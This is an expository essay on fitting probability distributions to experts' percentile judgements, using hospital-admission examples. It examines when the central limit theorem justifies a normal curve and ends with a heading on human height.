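# When a normal distribution is justified for modelling expert beliefs

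## How a few answers from an expert become a probability curve

Elicitation means asking an expert for probability judgements about an unknown quantity, such as the effect of an untested drug or the number of patients a hospital will admit next week. Analysts use it when data are scarce or cannot yet be collected. They want a belief distribution, which is the probabilities that one expert gives to every possible value of the quantity.

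O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, describes a typical case, a one-day workshop he led in July 2014 for a project commissioned by the UK Department of Health on the demand for health services in 2035. Five experts judged how much the rate of long-term illness among people aged 85 and over would change by then. The group settled on a probability of 0.2 that the rate would rise by more than 4%. This figure was a degree of belief rather than a frequency, because there will be only one 2035. O'Hagan traces this interpretation of probability back at least to Ramsey's work of 1926. Two informed people can hold different belief distributions for the same quantity without either having made a mistake.

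No expert can give a probability for every possible value, so the person running the elicitation asks for a few percentiles. A percentile is the value below which a stated share of the probability lies. An expert whose 90th percentile for admissions is 120 thinks there is a 90% chance of fewer than 120. The 50th percentile is the median, and the 25th and 75th are the quartiles. According to *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021), experts usually give three percentiles, most often the 5th, 50th and 95th. O'Hagan distrusts the outer ones. He asked people on one of his courses to imagine driving a taxi to Heathrow. He first asked some for a journey time they were 95% confident of beating, and others for one they were "almost sure" of beating. The answers averaged about 90 minutes in both groups. The sample was small, but the result suggests that "95%" means little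 more to most people than "very likely", and O'Hagan prefers to ask for quartiles.

Each answer gives one point on the expert's cumulative curve, which plots the probability that the true value of the quantity lies at or below each possible value. The curve rises from 0 on the left to 1 on the right, most steeply through the values the expert finds most likely. Plotting its steepness at each value gives the density, the hump-shaped curve most people picture when they hear the word "distribution". Three percentiles fix only three points on the cumulative curve, so somebody has to choose the rest of its shape.

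Most analysts join them with a distribution family, a set of curves that share one formula and differ only in a few adjustable numbers. Fitting means choosing those numbers so that the curve passes as near as possible to the expert's points. Practice has largely settled on least squares for this, as Pitcan (2026) notes in *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation*. If the expert gives probability $p_i$ to values up to $x_i$, and $F(x_i)$ is the probability that the curve gives to the same range, the analyst picks the curve that makes

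$$\sum_i \left(F(x_i) - p_i\right)^2$$

as small as possible.

### The normal distribution and two hospital forecasts

The best-known family is the normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve with density

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-(x-\mu)^2/(2\sigma^2)}.$$

A normal distribution is defined by its mean, $\mu$, and its standard deviation, $\sigma$. The mean sets the centre and, because the curve is symmetric, is also the median. The standard deviation sets the width, with about 68% of the probability within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95% within two. Every percentile is a fixed number of standard deviations from the mean, such as 1.28 for the 10th and 90th percentiles and 0.67 for the quartiles. Any two percentiles therefore determine the whole curve, including the probabilities it gives to values the expert never mentioned.

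Suppose a hospital manager gives 80, 100 and 120 as her 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for next week's admissions. Her median sets the mean of the normal distribution at 100. The 90th percentile is 1.2816 standard deviations above the mean, so the standard deviation is 20 / 1.2816, or about 15.6. The distribution's 10th percentile is then 80, so it matches all three of her answers. The analyst can now use it to calculate probabilities the manager wasn't asked for, such as a chance of about 1 in 1,500 of more than 150 admissions.

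An exact match to the normal is weaker evidence for it than it may seem, because other curves can fit the same answers. Gosling (2008), in *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions*, imagined an expert whose median and quartiles were exactly those of a normal, and found that practically any symmetric curve with a single peak could fit her judgements. The logistic distribution, a symmetric bell with somewhat fatter tails, also fits the hospital manager's answers of 80, 100 and 120 exactly. It gives a chance of about 1 in 240 of more than 150 admissions, six times the normal's figure, and the manager's answers provide no reason to prefer either curve.

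Now suppose a colleague of hers has heard that flu may be on its way, and gives 80, 100 and 160 as his 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. No normal distribution fits all three, because a normal's 10th and 90th percentiles are equally far from its median, and his are 20 below and 60 above. Other families with two adjustable numbers have a similar problem. Matching two of the expert's answers determines where the third point falls, so it will match the remaining answer only by luck. The lognormal distribution, which describes a positive quantity whose logarithm is normal, is skewed in the right direction for the colleague, but a lognormal that matches his 80 and 100 has its 90th percentile at 125 rather than 160.

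The normal that best fits the colleague's answers by least squares is almost exactly the manager's, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.6. It matches his answers at 80 and 100 but not at 160. He thinks there is a 10% chance of more than 160 admissions, while the fitted curve puts the chance below 1 in 10,000. This happens because the method measures errors in probability. At 160 the curve gives a cumulative probability of nearly 1.00 and he gave 0.90, so the error is only about 0.1. A normal that fitted the 160 much better would miss the other two points and have a larger total error. The manager and the colleague therefore end up with almost the same curve, even though they disagree sharply about the risk of a terrible week.

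When an expert's answers are less lopsided, the choice of distribution family matters less near the middle, but the tails still depend on it. *Getting Started with SHELF* (Oakley, 2021), a guide to software for a widely used elicitation method, gives a worked example in which two experts agree on quartiles of 25, 30 and 40 for a candidate's percentage of the vote. The software fits nine standard families. The fitted curves nearly agree at 40%, where they give cumulative probabilities between 0.767 and 0.775, compared with the experts' 0.75. However, their 95th percentiles range from about 49% to 64% of the vote.

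An analyst who wants to keep all three answers can use a family of distributions with more adjustable numbers. *Quantile-Parameterized Distributions for Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (Perepolkin, Lindström and Sahlin, 2025) surveys families whose adjustable numbers are the expert's percentiles. One of them, the Myerson distribution, is normal when the gaps on either side of the median are equal and skewed when they are not. It matches the colleague's 80, 100 and 160 exactly, but it also implies that fewer than 70 admissions is impossible and that there is a 1% chance of more than about 290. He said neither, and someone who works in a hospital is unlikely to believe that admissions could never fall below 70.

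### The argument for imposing a normal

Analysts therefore have to add an assumption to the expert's answers. Hanea and Nane note that a fitted family adds information to the expert's percentiles, and that the expert may not agree with it. Analysts often choose the assumption for weak reasons. Morgan, Wason and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters*, reviewed 41 publications on elicitation for clinical trials. In 33 of them the process ended in a standard family or model, and only one publication reported comparing several. When the chosen family fitted badly, researchers often seem to have kept it for mathematical convenience. The review also describes experts who felt that a symmetric distribution was "required" because their statistical training had repeatedly shown them normal distributions, so even an expert's symmetric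 answers can come from habit.

A better reason for choosing a normal distribution would come from the quantity itself. A well-known candidate is the central limit theorem, a group of results showing that sums of many independent contributions, none dominant, approach a normal distribution. The statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, presents the theorem as the theoretical basis for the normal distribution's wide use.

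Adamczewski (2024) applies this idea to expert beliefs in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a report published by the research group AI Impacts. The report re-examines a large survey in which AI researchers forecast when machines would reach various abilities. Earlier analysts had fitted a gamma distribution, a right-skewed family with two parameters, to each person's three answers without explaining why. Adamczewski objects that the results reflect this mathematical constraint as well as the experts' beliefs. But he allows exceptions where there is a strong theoretical justification. For example, an analyst may wish to impose a normal distribution, even on answers that no normal can match, if there is strong reason to believe that experts think, or ought to think, of the quantity as "a sum of many small independent contributions".

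He offers this as an illustration and does not argue for it at length. He also says he knows of no strong argument for any particular family of distributions in the case of the AI survey. Still, many users of the normal distribution take his claim for granted, and it contains several conditions that can hold or fail separately. The hospital example is a convenient way to examine them one at a time.

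The first requirement is that the quantity is a sum. Hospital admissions meet it because each person in the area adds 1 to the total if the hospital admits them and 0 if it does not. Many other quantities are not sums. For example, the value of an investment after twenty years of compound growth is a product of yearly factors, and the winning time in a race is the smallest of the runners' times.

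The contributions must also be many and small. A town of 100,000 people meets this condition, since each resident can change the week's total by at most one. A coach crash that sent forty people to the same emergency department would violate it, because that single event would account for much of the difference between one week and the next.

Independence is harder to satisfy. O'Hagan calls two quantities independent for an expert if news about one would not change her beliefs about the other. His example is the date of the next British general election and the date of the next total lunar eclipse visible from his home. Two neighbours' hospital admissions in winter are not independent. If one neighbour is admitted with flu, flu is probably going round, so the other is more likely to be admitted too.

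The last condition concerns the expert's own uncertainty, which can have a different structure from the quantity itself, even when that quantity is a sum of many independent contributions. Suppose that admissions come from a great many people, each with a small and independent chance of falling ill, and that the expected total is 100. The mathematics then fixes the spread as well as the shape. The standard deviation is about 10, the square root of the expected total, and the 10th and 90th percentiles are near 87 and 113. The manager's wider range of 80 to 120 could still be right, because she may not know that the expected total is 100. It could be 90 or 110, depending on how much illness there is in the town, and her uncertainty about that adds to the chance variation in the week's admissions. The level of illness is a shared unknown, something the expert is unsure of that would move many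 contributions in the same direction. The large number of residents does not determine what shape her uncertainty about that level should have.

Adamczewski's phrase "think (or ought to think)" covers two cases. If experts do think of the quantity as a sum of the right kind, a normal describes the beliefs they already hold, and an answer that clashes with it is probably a reporting error, such as a careless or rounded number. If they only ought to think of it that way, the normal describes beliefs they would reach by reasoning better, and the analyst who imposes it is correcting them. The colleague who answered 80, 100 and 160 could fit either case, or neither. If he gave the 160 because he had flu in mind, it was not a mistake, and a curve that gives it almost no probability discards the most useful thing he knew.

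## How adding many small independent effects produces a bell curve, and when it does not

The requirement that a quantity be the sum of many small, independent contributions comes from the central limit theorem. Mathematicians took about two centuries to work out how strictly each of these conditions must hold.

### From coin tosses to elementary errors

In 1733 Abraham de Moivre found the earliest version, a curve for the number of heads in a long run of coin tosses. In 100 tosses of a fair coin, the expected number of heads is 50 and the standard deviation is 5, so the curve puts about 68% of the probability between 45 and 55, the figure given in Quanta Magazine's *The Math That Explains Why Bell Curves Are Everywhere*. The exact probability of 45 to 55 heads, inclusive, is 73%. Most of the difference arises because the curve is smooth while heads come in whole numbers.

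In 1810 Pierre-Simon Laplace showed that the bell curve approximates the distribution of the sum of many independent quantities of almost any kind. Fischer (2011), in *A History of the Central Limit Theorem*, reports that nearly all nineteenth-century probabilists came to see this as something like a law of nature. The theorem's name probably goes back to a 1920 paper by George Pólya, who thought the result central to probability theory.

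Carl Friedrich Gauss derived the curve in 1809 to describe errors of measurement in astronomy and surveying. He assumed that the average of several readings is the most probable true value. As Fischer explains, his derivation left open whether real errors follow the curve or whether it was only a convenient hypothesis. In 1837 Gotthilf Hagen, a Prussian civil engineer, offered a physical reason why errors would follow it. He supposed that every error is the sum of an enormous number of "elementary errors", all of the same size and equally likely to be positive or negative. Daniel Bernoulli had used a similar model for pendulum clocks in 1780, and Thomas Young another in 1819, but Hagen was the first to state it as a general hypothesis.

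Muirhead, in *A Version of Hagen's Proof of the "Law of Error"*, gives the starting point of the calculation. Suppose there are $2m$ elementary errors of size $e$. The total error is $2pe$ when $m+p$ of them are positive and $m-p$ are negative, which has probability

$$P_p = \frac{(2m)!}{(m+p)!\,(m-p)!}\cdot\frac{1}{2^{2m}}.$$

The bell shape follows from this with a little algebra. Going from $p=j-1$ to $p=j$ multiplies the probability by $(m-j+1)/(m+j)$, which is close to $e^{-(2j-1)/m}$ when $m$ is large. Getting from zero to $p$ takes $p$ such steps, so the exponents 1, 3, 5 and so on add up. The first $p$ odd numbers sum to $p^2$, and therefore

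$$P_p \approx P_0\, e^{-p^2/m},$$

which is the formula of a normal distribution. For 100 coin tosses, where $m$ is 50, it makes 55 heads 0.607 times as likely as 50 heads. The exact ratio is 0.609.

Friedrich Bessel, the astronomer who had taught Hagen, doubted that such simple assumptions held universally, and in 1838 he published a more general version. The statistician Adolphe Quetelet promoted using the methods of error theory on biological and social data, and for a long time the prevailing opinion was that almost everything in nature followed a normal distribution. Adamczewski's "sum of many small independent contributions" is essentially Hagen's hypothesis, applied to an expert's uncertainty instead of a surveyor's errors.

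### What the theorem requires

Hagen's elementary errors were no more than coin tosses, and the modern theorem covers far more. Let $X_1, \dots, X_n$ be independent contributions that all have the same distribution, of whatever shape, with mean $\mu$ and a finite standard deviation $\sigma$. Their sum, $S_n$, has mean $n\mu$. Its standard deviation is only $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, because for independent quantities it is the variances (the squares of the standard deviations) that add. Zhou (2022), in *Lecture 20*, of a probability course, proves that as $n$ grows

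$$\frac{S_n - n\mu}{\sigma\sqrt{n}} \;\longrightarrow\; N(0,1).$$

The arrow means that the probability of the left-hand side falling below any given value approaches the corresponding probability for a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The subtraction and division are necessary because the raw sum keeps shifting and widening as contributions are added, and only its shape settles. The contributions must be jointly independent. Independence between every pair is not enough, because Zhou also constructs a sum that meets this condition but is almost always zero.

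Real contributions are rarely identical. A frail 90-year-old and a healthy teenager do not have the same chance of going into hospital next week. The Lindeberg–Feller version of the theorem, which mathematicians completed in the 1920s and 1930s, lets every contribution have its own distribution. Measure each $X_i$ as a deviation from its own mean, and let $s_n^2$ be the sum of all the variances. Then $S_n/s_n$ approaches a normal distribution if, for every positive number $\varepsilon$,

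$$\frac{1}{s_n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E\!\left[X_i^2\,;\,|X_i| > \varepsilon s_n\right] \;\longrightarrow\; 0.$$

Here $E$ means the average, and the sum counts only those occasions when a contribution exceeds $\varepsilon s_n$ in size. This is the Lindeberg condition. Some share of the total variance comes from occasions when a single contribution is large compared with the standard deviation of the whole sum. The condition requires that share to shrink to zero as the number of contributions grows, whether "large" means half of that standard deviation, a hundredth of it, or any other fixed fraction. Lyon points out in *Why are Normal Distributions Normal?* that each individual variance must therefore be small compared with the total.

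Even if each effect contributes only a small share of the variance, the total may not follow a bell curve. Consider a village of 1,000 people, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of a hospital admission this week. Each villager accounts for only a thousandth of the variance. But the expected total is 1 and the standard deviation is also about 1, so a single admission moves the total by about one standard deviation. Almost all the variance comes from these large, individually unlikely changes. The resulting distribution is far from a bell curve. There is a 37% chance of no admissions, and a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would put 16% of its probability below zero. Adding more people wouldn't help if the expected total stayed at 1. The total for the town of 100,000 in the earlier example is much closer to normal because its expected value is 100 and its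 standard deviation is about 10, so one admission moves it by only a tenth of a standard deviation.

The Lindeberg condition is slightly stricter than necessary. The sum of independent normal quantities is exactly normal however unequal they are, so a dominant contribution does not stop the total from being close to normal if it is itself normal. JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), the international guide to measurement uncertainty, allows for this in its statement of the theorem, which requires the total variance to be much larger than the variance from any single non-normal contribution.

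### Why adding wears away the original shape

Adding up dice rolls shows the process at a small scale. One die has a flat distribution, with each number from 1 to 6 equally likely. Two dice have 36 combinations. Six of them total 7, and the count falls steadily to one for a total of 2 or 12, so the distribution is a triangle. Three dice have 216 combinations, of which 27 total 10 and only one totals 3, and the distribution is already a rounded hump. Middling totals are more common because high numbers on some dice can offset low ones on others, while an extreme total requires every die to be extreme in the same direction.

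The general rule is that the distribution of a sum blends the distributions of its parts. If $f(x)$ is the probability that one quantity equals $x$ and $g(y)$ the probability that another, independent one equals $y$, then the probability that they add up to $s$ is

$$h(s) = \sum_x f(x)\,g(s-x).$$

Adding two independent effects convolves their distributions, which means averaging shifted copies of one, using the other as weights. This smooths out corners and gaps. It also reduces lopsidedness, at a rate that can be calculated using two standard measures of shape.

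Skewness is the average of the cubed deviation from the mean, divided by $\sigma^3$. It is zero for any symmetric distribution and positive when the longer tail is on the right. Suppose $X$ and $Y$ are independent and both have mean zero. Expanding the cube of their sum gives

$$E[(X+Y)^3] = E[X^3] + 3E[X^2]E[Y] + 3E[X]E[Y^2] + E[Y^3].$$

The two middle terms vanish because $E[X]$ and $E[Y]$ are zero, so the average cubes simply add. For $n$ identical contributions the average cube is therefore $n$ times as large as for one. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{n}$ times as large, and its cube $n^{3/2}$ times. Dividing the first by the second leaves

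$$\text{skewness of the sum} = \frac{\text{skewness of one contribution}}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Excess kurtosis similarly measures the weight of the tails. It is the average fourth power of the deviation, divided by $\sigma^4$, minus 3. Subtracting 3 makes it zero for a normal distribution. The same kind of expansion shows that $E[X^4]-3\sigma^4$ adds up across independent contributions. This sum grows in proportion to $n$, while the fourth power of the standard deviation grows as $n^2$, so the excess kurtosis of the sum is that of one contribution divided by $n$.

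Cumulants are an infinite series of measures that describe a distribution, starting with its mean and variance. If the sum is rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, every cumulant after the second shrinks towards zero as more effects are added, and the later ones shrink faster. In a normal distribution, these later cumulants are all zero. *Central Limit Theorem(s)* (2024), a set of online notes, presents this argument and fairly describes it as true but unilluminating, though it does have the advantage of giving numbers.

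For a resident of the town with a 1 in 1,000 chance of admission, the skewness is 31.6 and the excess kurtosis is 995. Both are so large because nearly everyone contributes 0 and very few contribute 1. For the total across the town's 100,000 residents, the skewness is 31.6 divided by the square root of 100,000, or 0.1, and the excess kurtosis is 995 divided by 100,000, or 0.01. In the village of 1,000, both are still about 1. The more lopsided each contribution is, the more contributions it takes for the total to be close to normal.

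### The centre settles before the tails

The theorem describes what happens as $n$ grows without limit, and an analyst always has some particular $n$. The Berry–Esseen theorem gives a guarantee for that case. Let $\beta$ be the average of $|X-\mu|^3$ divided by $\sigma^3$, and let $\Phi$ be the cumulative curve of the standard normal. Then for identical contributions, at every value of $x$,

$$\left|\,P\!\left(\frac{S_n-n\mu}{\sigma\sqrt{n}}\le x\right)-\Phi(x)\right| \;\le\; C\,\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

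Halving the guaranteed error takes four times as many contributions. The smallest valid value of the constant $C$ is still unknown. According to *The Berry-Esseen Constant Conjecture is Eventually True* (He and Cheng, 2026), it is at least 0.4097, and 0.4690 is large enough for every distribution and every $n$. The paper proves that 0.4097 suffices once $n$ is big enough, although the threshold it gives has about 43 quadrillion digits. For contributions with only two possible values, such as coin tosses and hospital admissions, Schulz had already proved that 0.4097 suffices for every $n$.

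With 100 tosses of a fair coin, $\beta$ is 1 and the bound is 4.1 percentage points. The actual error is almost that large, since the chance of 50 heads or fewer is 54.0% and the normal curve gives 50%. The bound for the town's 100,000 residents is also 4.1 points, because each resident's contribution to the total is much more lopsided than a coin toss.

An error of 4 percentage points hardly matters near the middle of the distribution, but it is enormous in the tail, where the probability itself may be one in a thousand or one in a million. The bound limits only the absolute error, so it is not useful for rare events. For the town, the normal distribution and the exact calculation both give a 14.7% chance of more than 110 admissions, if the analyst starts counting at 110.5 to allow for whole numbers. For more than 130 admissions, the exact chance is about 1 in 590 and the normal gives 1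 in 880. For more than 150, the exact chance is about 1 in 820,000 and the normal gives 1 in 4.6 million, which is too small by a factor of more than five.

The leftover skewness explains this pattern. If $\gamma$ is the skewness of the sum, and $z$ is the distance from the mean in standard deviations, the main part of the error in the cumulative probability (apart from the effect of whole numbers) is

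$$\frac{\gamma}{6}\,(1-z^2)\,\varphi(z),$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. This shrinks to nothing in the far tail, but the tail probability shrinks faster. Their ratio grows roughly as the cube of $z$, so a skewness too slight to notice at one standard deviation can ruin an estimate at five.

Symmetric contributions have no skewness and converge much faster. JCGM gives an example with three equal rectangular distributions. A rectangular distribution is flat between two limits, like the error from a digital scale that rounds to the nearest gram, which could be anything up to half a gram either way. If each of the three has half-width $a$, each has variance $a^2/3$, so their sum has variance $a^2$ and a standard deviation of exactly $a$. The sum cannot lie more than $3a$ from its centre. For a distance of $t$ standard deviations, with $t$ between 1 and 3, the chance of falling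 further out than that on either side is

$$\frac{(3-t)^3}{24}.$$

Setting this to 0.05 gives $t = 1.937$, and setting it to 0.01 gives $t = 2.379$. For a normal distribution, the values are 1.960 and 2.576. The table also includes one and two rectangles for comparison.

| Distribution | Half-width of 95% interval, in standard deviations | Half-width of 99% interval | Furthest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
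| One rectangle | 1.65 | 1.71 | 1.73 |
| Sum of two | 1.90 | 2.20 | 2.45 |
| Sum of three | 1.937 | 2.379 | 3 |
| Normal | 1.960 | 2.576 | no limit |

For the sum of three equal rectangular distributions, the normal gives a 95% interval that is right to about 1%. Its 99% interval is 8% too wide, and it puts a probability of about 1 in 370 beyond three standard deviations, where the sum has none. In this example, the normal errs on the side of caution. JCGM notes that for any confidence level above about 91.7%, the normal interval is wider than the true one for every sum of rectangular distributions, whatever their number and widths. With right-skewed contributions such as hospital admissions, the normal errs in the dangerous direction by making very high totals look rarer than they are.

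### One large yes-or-no event

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a neighbouring hospital closes for the week, which would send 60 extra patients to the town's hospital. Ordinary admissions still average 100 with a standard deviation of 10. The distribution of total admissions now has two humps, at 100 and 160, with a mean of 130 and a standard deviation of 31.6. A normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation peaks at 130, which is one of the least likely totals between the humps. It gives a 25% chance of between 120 and 140 admissions, but the true chance is about 2%.

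The closure accounts for 900 of the total variance of 1,000. Adding more small contributions would bring the total closer to a normal distribution only by reducing that share. When an event with even odds is added to a normal background, the two humps merge into one if the event accounts for half of the variance or less. In this example, the town would have to be nine times as large, with 900 expected admissions and a standard deviation of 30, while the closure still added 60 patients.

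The calculation for unequal contributions makes "none dominant" into a matter of degree. If contribution $i$ supplies a share $w_i$ of the total variance and has excess kurtosis $\kappa_i$, the excess kurtosis of the sum is

$$\sum_i w_i^2\,\kappa_i.$$

An even-odds event has an excess kurtosis of −2. If it contributes 90% of the total's variance, it gives the total an excess kurtosis of about −1.6. At 50% the figure is −0.5, and at 10% it is only −0.02. Because the formula squares each contribution's share of the variance, a contribution has to be quite large to change the shape much.

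That is less true of unlikely events, whose effects are lopsided as well as large. If the chance of the closure is only 10%, the mean is 106 and the standard deviation is 20.6. The chance of more than 150 admissions is then 8.4%, nearly all of it from the second hump, which is small and easy to overlook. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation puts that chance at only 1.6%. The flu that the hospital manager's colleague had heard about could be such a risk.

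### Rare and enormous contributions

The theorem also requires the variance to be finite. For example, a lamp might flash in random directions towards a very long, straight wall one kilometre away. Half of the flashes land within one kilometre of the point on the wall nearest the lamp, about 6% land more than 10 kilometres from it, and 0.6% land more than 100 kilometres from it. The variance of these positions is infinite because distant flashes become rarer too slowly to offset the squares of their distances. The positions follow a Cauchy distribution, and the average position of a million flashes has exactly the same distribution as the position of one.

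The Cauchy and the normal are both stable laws, a family of distributions that Paul Lévy studied in the 1920s. A distribution is stable if the sum of independent copies has the same shape as one copy, apart from a shift and a change of scale. Stable laws are the only distributions that a rescaled sum of independent contributions from the same distribution can approach as more are added, and the normal is the only stable law with a finite variance. If the chance of a contribution larger than $x$ falls off as $x^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 2, the spread of the sum of $n$ contributions grows as $n^{1/\alpha}$ instead of $\sqrt{n}$, and the largest contribution remains a sizeable part of the total however many there are.

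Quantities in a hospital or a building project are always finite, and a limit on the size of the contributions restores the theorem. But the sum may still approach a normal distribution too slowly for the theorem to be useful. If the wall in the lamp example ends 1,000 kilometres away in each direction, only about one flash in 1,600 misses it. The positions of the flashes that hit now have a finite variance, but their excess kurtosis is about 520, and it would take the sum of about 5,000 flashes to reduce that to 0.1.

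Finite variances can also be misleading when the contributions are unequal. Zhou gives an example in which every contribution has a variance of exactly 1. In one case, contribution number $k$ is usually 0, is sometimes 1 or −1, and with probability $0.75/k^2$ jumps to $k$ or $-k$. The jumps supply three quarters of the variance, and the Lindeberg condition fails. For 10,000 contributions, the standard deviation of the sum is 100. But in more than 99 runs out of 100 no jump exceeds 100, and the typical spread is that of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of only about 50. A few dozen runs would probably look like a bell curve and give no sign that a jump of several thousand was possible.

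### Effects that multiply

Many effects change a quantity by a percentage instead of a fixed amount. Suppose ten independent factors each multiply a quantity by 1.5 or divide it by 1.5, with equal chance. If the quantity starts at 1, its final median is also 1, because five increases and five decreases cancel out. Its mean is much higher, at about 2.2. Each factor averages $(1.5 + 1/1.5)/2$, or about 1.083, and because the factors are independent, the mean of their product is the product of their means, $1.083^{10}$. Possible values range from about 0.02 to nearly 58.

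The standard deviation is 3.8. A normal distribution with a mean of 2.2 and a standard deviation of 3.8 gives a 28% chance of a negative value, which is impossible. The central limit theorem does still apply, but to the logarithm. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum,

$$\log(F_1 F_2 \cdots F_{10}) = \log F_1 + \log F_2 + \cdots + \log F_{10},$$

and each term here is $+0.41$ or $-0.41$ with equal chance. The sum of the logarithms is therefore roughly normal, and the quantity itself is roughly lognormal. Adding more factors of the same size makes the logarithm closer to normal and the quantity more skewed, so there is no number of factors at which a normal distribution for the quantity becomes reasonable.

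The size of the factors matters more than their number. With ten factors that are each 1.01 or 1/1.01, the median is still 1, the mean is 1.0005, and the lognormal is almost indistinguishable from a normal. Lyon observes that this happens whenever a lognormal's variance is small compared with its mean, and that many quantities that seem normal may be lognormal. The choice between adding and multiplying therefore matters little when the expert knows a quantity to within a few per cent, but it matters a lot when the expert's uncertainty spans a factor of ten.

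### The largest or smallest of many

Suppose a ward has 100 patients whose remaining stays are independent and average one week. If each patient has the same chance of leaving on any given day, however long they have been there, the stays follow an exponential distribution, which has a skewness of 2. The total number of bed-weeks the patients will use is the sum of these stays, with a mean of 100, a standard deviation of 10 and a skewness of 0.2. This total is close to symmetric, with 10th and 90th percentiles about 12 below and 13 above the median. Other quantities depend on many independent contributions without adding or multiplying them.

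The date on which the ward empties depends on the same 100 stays, but it is their maximum. The chance that the ward is empty by week $x$ is the chance that every patient has left by then,

$$\left(1-e^{-x}\right)^{100}.$$

This gives a median of 5.0 weeks, a 10th percentile of 3.8 and a 90th of 6.9, so the 90th percentile is 1.9 weeks above the median while the 10th is only 1.2 weeks below it. More patients would not make the distribution more symmetric. Increasing the number of patients from 100 to 10,000 reduces the skewness of the total from 0.2 to 0.02, but the skewness of the emptying date stays at about 1.14. Short stays offset long ones in the total, whereas the emptying date depends only on the longest stay.

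Maxima have three types of limiting distribution, called extreme-value laws, and none of them is normal. After suitable shifting and scaling, both the emptying date and the maximum of many normal quantities approach the Gumbel distribution, which has cumulative curve $\exp(-e^{-x})$. Contributions whose tails fall off as a power of $x$ lead to the heavier-tailed Fréchet distribution, and many kinds of contribution with a fixed upper limit lead to a reversed Weibull distribution. Hydrologists need these laws because the worst flood of a year is a maximum. The statistician Richard De Veaux, quoted in Quanta Magazine on the "hundred-year flood", thinks modelling extreme events is now probably as important as modelling the average.

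The limiting distributions for minima are mirror images of those for maxima. The time until the first of the 100 patients leaves is exponentially distributed with a mean of a hundredth of a week, or about 1.7 hours. With 10,000 patients the mean would be about one minute, but the distribution would still be exponential, with its peak at zero and a skewness of 2.

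## Whether we can know that a quantity is such a sum

Nobody can check the theorem's conditions without knowing what the contributions are. The philosopher Lyon argues that scientists usually skip this step. His 2014 paper collects passages from biology, engineering and finance textbooks that explain bell curves by citing the central limit theorem, typically mentioning only a large number of small influences. Lyon accepts the mathematics, but argues that citing the theorem does not explain anything about snowflakes or exam marks until someone shows that its conditions hold for those quantities, and he thinks that for many of them they do not.

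### Bread and steel

One of his examples is a batch of 100 loaves meant to weigh 1,000 grams each. The baker mismeasures each ingredient slightly and the oven drives off varying amounts of moisture, so the weights supposedly follow a bell curve. A loaf's weight is at least a sum: flour, water, sugar, salt and yeast, minus the water lost in baking. But the sum has only six terms, and they are very unequal. A simple recipe calls for about 625 grams of flour and 375 grams of water.

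Suppose the baker weighs everything carefully except the flour, which she judges by eye. Her error on the flour is equally likely to be anything up to 35 grams either way, and the other five errors have standard deviations of 5 grams each. The flour error accounts for about three quarters of the variance. The total error has an excess kurtosis of about −0.7, which is closer to that of the flour's flat distribution (−1.2) than to that of a normal distribution (0).

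The weights could still be normal if the flour errors were themselves normal, but then summing the errors would not be what made the weights normal. Lyon considers setting the flour and water aside and applying the theorem to the remaining four items. Four can be enough if they are symmetric and of similar size, as in the earlier example of three rectangular errors, but nobody who cites the loaves seems to have checked whether these four meet those conditions.

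A quantity can also depend on many factors without being their sum. An engineering textbook says that the tensile strength of a steel part (the pull it can bear before breaking) follows a bell curve because many things affect it, including the percentages of manganese, chromium, nickel and silicon, the heat treatment and the machining. Lyon points out that none of these is a strength. Adding a percentage of nickel to a heat treatment, or multiplying the two, does not give a strength in megapascals.

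A former rocket engineer, in a critical review of Lyon's paper on the blog Stratigery, replies that factories can and do measure these things, such as the soaking time and quench temperature of a heat treatment. Measuring them does not put them in the same units, but calculus can, provided the variations are small. If the strength $S$ depends smoothly on measured causes $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with typical values $\bar{x}_i$, then

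$$S \approx S_0 + \sum_i \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\,(x_i - \bar{x}_i),$$

where $S_0$ is the strength when every cause has its typical value. Each derivative converts a change in one cause into a change in strength, so every term is in megapascals and the terms add up. I think this rescues the steel example in principle.

 

It also shows how much the textbook left out, since an engineer would still have to know that the variations are small enough for a straight-line approximation, that the causes vary independently and that no term dominates. The reviewer's experience is a reason to check these conditions. Workers who thinned the domes of rocket tanks in acid tended to pull them out as soon as they were within tolerance, so the domes were consistently heavier than the design weight.

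### Assuming that suitable factors exist

Few people who cite the theorem have done this kind of analysis. Lyon suspects that they rely on a looser idea, that some set of small factors must add up in the right way because so many things affect a quantity and there are so many ways to split, combine and rescale them.

He objects that the same reasoning would apply to quantities that are clearly not normal. Suppose the heights of the men at a university, $H$, are normal with a mean of 175 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm. Define a new quantity $G$ by adding 40 cm to every height below 175 cm and subtracting 40 cm from all the others. $G$ has exactly as many causes as $H$, and just as many ways to split and recombine them, so if having many causes were enough to make $H$ normal, it would make $G$ normal too. But the values of $G$ pile up just above 135 cm and just below 215 cm, and only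 about 1 man in 370 has a $G$ between 165 and 185 cm.

One objection is that $G$ is artificial. Lyon replies that the theorem doesn't require a quantity to be natural, and that two natural quantities can't always both be normal. An object's weight depends on the product of its length, width, height and density, so if lengths are exactly normal, weights cannot be. The straight-line approximation offers a better way to distinguish height from $G$. Height presumably responds smoothly to small changes in its causes, whereas $G$ jumps by 80 cm when a man's height crosses 175 cm. But this argument requires knowing how a quantity responds to its causes, not just that it has many.

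A bell curve in the data is compatible with the conditions of the central limit theorem but doesn't show that they hold, because many different processes can produce the same curve. Lyon takes this point, which the biologist Steven Frank made in 2009, as an answer to another reply, that if a quantity has many causes and its measured values form a bell curve, the best explanation may be that the causes satisfy the theorem. Observing the curve tells us only that one of the processes that can produce it did so. Each version of the theorem describes some of these processes, and nobody has a complete list.

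This reply helps even less with expert beliefs, because it needs a histogram of measured values, and a forecast of a single event has none. The analyst has only the expert's percentiles, which many different curves can fit.

### Human height

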